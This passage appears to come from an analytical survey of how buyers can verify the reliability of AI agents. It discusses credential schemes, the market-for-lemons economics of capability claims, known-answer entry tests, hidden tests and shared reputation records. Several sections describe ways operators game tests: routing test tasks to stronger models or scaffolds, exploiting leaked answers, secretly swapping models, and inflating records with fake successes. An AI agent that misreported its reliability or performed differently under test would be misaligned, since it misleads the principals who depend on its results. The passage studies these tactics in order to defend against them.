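A judge that reads only the card can flag a claim of 94.7% accuracy as unsupported, but it can't tell whether the claim is false. It could also flag an honest developer that stated its agent's true success rate without evidence. Screening the text therefore helps against manipulation but doesn't help identify reliable agents.

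### Claims that others have checked

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) proposes a richer description called AgentFacts. It uses Verifiable Credentials, a web standard for statements that an issuer signs and can revoke. An AgentFacts file can include performance scores, error rates, the date of the last audit, the auditor's name and a link to the audit records. Each client decides which issuers to trust and can require at least two independent audits.

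The credential proves who made a claim, so its value depends on the issuer and on what the issuer measured. In the paper's example, Salesforce both provides a translation agent and issues its certificate. The file gives a performance score of 4.8 without a scale or a set of tasks, and an error rate of 0.003 that might count only failed requests and not wrong translations. A principal couldn't estimate the agent's chance of success from either number. Raskar and colleagues report no experiment testing whether certified agents perform better than others.

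*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) goes further by testing the agent on a sample task. The operator first picks rules from a shared library that define what counts as a correct output. The agent then carries out the task in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which code it ran. Independent verifiers check the output against the rules, and a blockchain stores the result. An agent that passes gets "verified" status.

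One sample task is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 60% of the time still has a 60% chance of passing. The protected environment also covers only the code inside it, so if the agent calls a model on another company's servers, the proposed receipts can show which server it contacted but not which model answered.

Goenka and colleagues plan to add success rates, speed and user ratings from agents' later work, with more weight on recent results. A principal would learn more from these than from the initial check. However, the design also lets people trade tokens linked to agents and value the tokens using the same performance data, which would give operators another reason to inflate that data. Goenka and colleagues leave performance measurements and tests against attacks, including false claims and fake registrations, to future work.

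### How false claims can drive out reliable agents

Unverified claims can also affect which agents stay in the market. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones (lemons) will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw, and the average price falls.

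Suppose half of the agents succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 60% of the time, and buyers pay 100 times the success rate they expect. If all the agents describe themselves the same way, buyers expect 75% and pay 75. If a reliable agent costs 80 to run, its operator leaves the market. Buyers then find only unreliable agents and pay 60. If the reliable agent costs 70 to run, its operator can stay but earns nothing extra for the agent's reliability.

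Mittal proves that buyers can't use free claims to tell reliable agents from unreliable ones. If one description brought in more money than another, every operator would use it, and buyers would learn nothing from it. If reliability also costs money and is rewarded only through buyers' beliefs, no operator will invest in it.

The remedy is to make false claims expensive. Let g be what an unreliable agent gains by passing as reliable, c_H the cost to a reliable agent of proving itself, and c the extra cost to an unreliable agent of faking the same proof. Honest claims can then separate the two kinds when

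c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H

The second condition is the same as c_H + c > g, so the full cost of faking the proof must exceed the gain. If proof is free for a reliable agent, the condition becomes c > g. Mittal proposes that agents publish a success rate with the benchmark, sample size, date, model version and an expiry date, and that buyers support this with tests, outside evaluators and records of past work.

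This is an economic analysis, not a measurement of any real market. Mittal also ran a simulation in which sellers had success rates of 55% or 92%. Without verification, nearly all stopped investing in reliability within a few rounds. When faking cost 1.5 times the gain, 58% of sellers invested. The simulation used no language models, and its results follow from the assumed costs and success rates.

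The collapse is least likely where buyers can check results. A buyer that runs a test suite on every repair and records the outcomes doesn't have to rely on agents' claims. Payment by outcome also rewards reliable agents. The argument for collapse is strongest for work that is hard to check and for buyers who hire an agent only once.

Mittal describes agents' overclaiming as mostly sincere, but the formal model assumes that every seller knows its own type. A penalty for false claims, like the payments discussed earlier, deters only operators that know their agents are unreliable.

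### Testing the assumptions

Past records can raise the cost of a false claim, but only if the seller has to keep its identity. Mittal estimates the future income that an overclaiming agent risks at roughly

δ / (1 − δ) × p × g

where δ is the present value of 1 received in the next period, p is the chance of getting caught in each period, and g is now the gain per period. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the agent risks 1.8 times its gain, so honesty pays. With p = 0.1, it risks only 0.9 times its gain. If the operator can return under a new name and regain buyers' trust after one period, even certain detection costs it only about one period's gain.

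Outside evaluators can be dishonest too, especially if the operators they evaluate pay them. An unreliable agent that would gain $60 from a false certificate could offer the evaluator nearly that much. Mittal suggests that evaluators put up a bond, which they lose if a repeat evaluation shows that they inflated the result. If the chance of a repeat is 5%, the bond must exceed $60 / 0.05 = $1,200 to make a $60 bribe unprofitable.

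Mittal also recommends that evaluators publish everything needed to repeat an evaluation, including the test tasks. This makes fraud easier to detect, but it lets operators prepare their agents for the next evaluation. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the tasks before the evaluation and the tasks themselves afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that the evaluator didn't change the tasks, but the evaluator needs new ones for each evaluation.

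A corrupt evaluator needn't ruin the market, since buyers can compare its certificates with their own results and stop trusting it. But they can check only the agents they have already hired, and by then an agent may have earned back what its false certificate cost.

### An entry test with known answers

A principal can test newcomers itself by giving them tasks whose answers it already knows. Suppose it sets ten tasks and admits agents that get at least eight right. If tasks are independent, an agent that succeeds with probability p passes with probability

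45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

On a 10-task test with a pass mark of 80%, an agent with a 0.9 success rate has a 93% chance of passing, and one with a 0.6 success rate has a 17% chance. Longer tests with the same pass mark separate these two agents better.

| Test | Agent at 0.9 passes | Agent at 0.8 passes | Agent at 0.6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 68% | 17% |
| 16 of 20 | 96% | 63% | 5% |
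| 32 of 40 | 98% | 59% | 0.6% |

Agents whose true success rate equals the pass mark pass only somewhat more than half the time, however long the test is. The principal should therefore set the mark between the success rates of the agents it wants and those it wants to exclude, rather than at the success rate it requires.

The share of passing agents that are reliable depends on the mix of applicants. If half of the applicants are at 0.9 and half at 0.6, about 85% of those that pass the ten-task test will be reliable. If only one applicant in ten is at 0.9 and the rest are at 0.6, the share drops to 38%.

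The principal can also ask for a forecast before each test task. The forecasts give an early indication of the agent's calibration, but ten results are too few to fit a correction. If an agent forecasts 95% on average and succeeds on eight of the ten tasks, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 13 points. Combining the ten results with the record of earlier newcomers is safer. If those agents succeeded 70% of the time and the principal gives that average the weight of 20 tasks, its starting estimate of the new agent's success rate is (14 + 8) / 30 = 73%.

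### New names and the cost to newcomers

If registering a new name is free, an unreliable agent can take the test repeatedly. With a success rate of 0.6 per task, it has a 60% chance of passing the test at least once in five attempts. A fee for each attempt limits this because the unreliable agent needs about six attempts on average to pass, while the reliable one needs 1.08.

These numbers fit Mittal's condition. With a fee of f, passing the test costs a reliable agent 1.08f on average and an unreliable one about 6f. If passing is worth $60 to either operator, the fee must be above about $10 to deter the unreliable agent and below about $56 to avoid deterring the reliable one. The operator's own spending on the test tasks counts towards the fee, so ten unpaid tasks that cost $1 each to attempt would be nearly enough to deter the unreliable agent.

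An operator that sincerely overrates an agent with a 0.6 success rate will still pay the fee, but the test rejects that agent 83% of the time. A few failures also give the operator good reason to lower its estimate.

These safeguards also make entry harder for honest newcomers. A reliable agent fails the ten-task test 7% of the time, and a small developer may not be able to afford the fee. If 20 buyers each run their own test, the agent has to complete 200 unpaid tasks and has a 23% chance of passing all 20 tests. A single evaluation that all the buyers accept would need ten tasks, or 40 for a much more reliable result. Avoiding repeated tests is the best economic reason to use outside evaluators, despite the risk of corruption.

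A principal can lower the cost of entry by paying for the test tasks and taking a refundable deposit instead of a fee. It can also start newcomers on small, easily checked jobs. But if agents can get new names for free, it can't treat newcomers much better than agents with bad records, because those agents would return under new names. Tying the record to a registered company makes this harder, though it also excludes some honest developers who have no company.

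### Passing without being reliable

Leaked tasks quickly weaken a test. If the operator of the 0.6 agent has the answers to three of the ten tasks, the agent's chance of passing rises from 17% to 42%, and with five answers it rises to 68%. Each applicant sees the tasks it attempts, so a principal that reuses tasks leaks them to every operator that applies, including those that will apply again under another name.

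An operator can also give a test more resources than ordinary work. The first ten tasks from a new client are easy to recognise as a test, particularly if they are unpaid. The operator could send them to a stronger model, raise the reasoning effort or let the agent check its work more thoroughly. It could also use a better scaffold for the test than for the paid work. GPT-5.2's success rates in the two MarketBench scaffolds were 74% and 48%. An agent with a 74% success rate would pass the ten-task test about half the time, while one with a 48% rate would pass only 4% of the time.

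To measure an agent's ordinary effort, a principal can hide known-answer tasks among paid ones. If one task in 20 is a hidden test, 200 tasks yield ten results at an extra cost of about 5%. The hidden tasks have to look like the others. One good source is recently completed work that someone has checked and that neither the agent nor its operator has seen. Mittal also recommends known-answer tasks but gives no data on how often operators treat them differently from other tasks.

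Hidden tests can also reveal that an operator has replaced the model. An announced change calls for a new record, and Mittal would also require a new evaluation. If the change is unannounced, the principal has to rely on results, and the drift test described earlier took about 75 tasks to detect a fall in success rate from 0.90 to 0.75. If the cheaper model saves the operator $0.40 per task, the operator gains about $30 before the test detects the change. The replacement is profitable unless getting caught costs the operator more than that in lost business.

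### Records that buyers share

Sharing results would let buyers detect problems much sooner. Suppose 20 buyers each give an agent five tasks a month. Each buyer alone would need eight months to collect the 40 results that can reveal a 15-point gap at a stated 0.90, but all 20 together would need only about 12 days. If the buyers each had to detect a replaced model separately, the operator in the example could save $600 before the last buyer noticed, compared with $30 if they pooled their results.

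Most current registries don't collect such results. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six schemes for registering and finding agents or tools, and none of the six entries mentions collecting task outcomes from buyers. The MCP Registry, for instance, confirms that a publisher controls a GitHub account or web domain, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives identities to agents built with Microsoft's tools. The comparison lists AgentFacts as a proof of concept.

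*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a registry with basic, enhanced and advanced authentication. All three levels check identity, for example by matching an agent's certificate to its web domain, so an agent could have advanced authentication even if it failed every task. Tests of the prototype measured its speed, which exceeded 19,000 registrations a second.

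Goenka and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, as having separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. Storing feedback permanently would stop an operator from deleting bad feedback, but it wouldn't make the feedback true or stop the operator from starting again with a new identity.

Operators can corrupt a shared record by posing as buyers. An agent that has completed 24 of 40 real tasks has a success rate of 60%. If its operator adds 60 invented successes, its recorded rate rises to 84%. Requiring proof of payment doesn't help much, since the operator would be paying itself and lose only the marketplace's commission. Competitors can also report false failures. A principal can reduce both problems by giving more weight to buyers it knows, but then reports from new buyers would have little influence, and the agents they hire would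 get little credit for their work. Mittal warns that reputation systems can favour established sellers in this way.

Even honest records are not always comparable, because one buyer's tasks may be harder than another's, or its tests may reject more correct work. A useful entry would include the type of task, the agent's forecast, the outcome, how the buyer checked it, and the model version and scaffold if the operator disclosed them. Buyers may not want to reveal this much about their work, and a buyer that shares its results helps its competitors without necessarily getting anything in return.

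### Errors that agents have in common

Using agents from several developers doesn't make their errors independent. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, such agents shared wrong forecasts. Mittal attributes shared errors to common training data and prompts. Two agents with different names may also run on the same model, and their cards don't have to identify it.

Shared errors matter most when a principal relies on a second agent to succeed where the first has failed. Suppose three agents each complete 80% of tasks. If their failures are independent, all three fail on only 0.8% of tasks. Now suppose 10% of tasks are too hard for all three, and each agent independently completes 89% of the others. Each still completes about 80% overall, but all three fail on about 10% of tasks, so trying the second and third agents when the first fails raises the completion rate only from about 80% to about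 90%.

In a chain of agents, where each step must succeed, shared errors have the opposite effect. Mittal gives the example of three agents that are each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the final result is right 61% of the time. It is right 85% of the time if they all fail on the same tasks, and 55% of the time if no two of them fail on the same task. The agents' separate records are the same in all three cases, so a principal can't tell from them which case applies.

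A principal can measure how much two agents' failures overlap by giving both the same sample of tasks. If each fails 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both should fail on about 4% of the tasks. If both fail on 15%, the second agent is a poor backup for the first, whoever developed it. The principal has to pay for both attempts, but can't learn the overlap from the agents' self-reports or their separate records.
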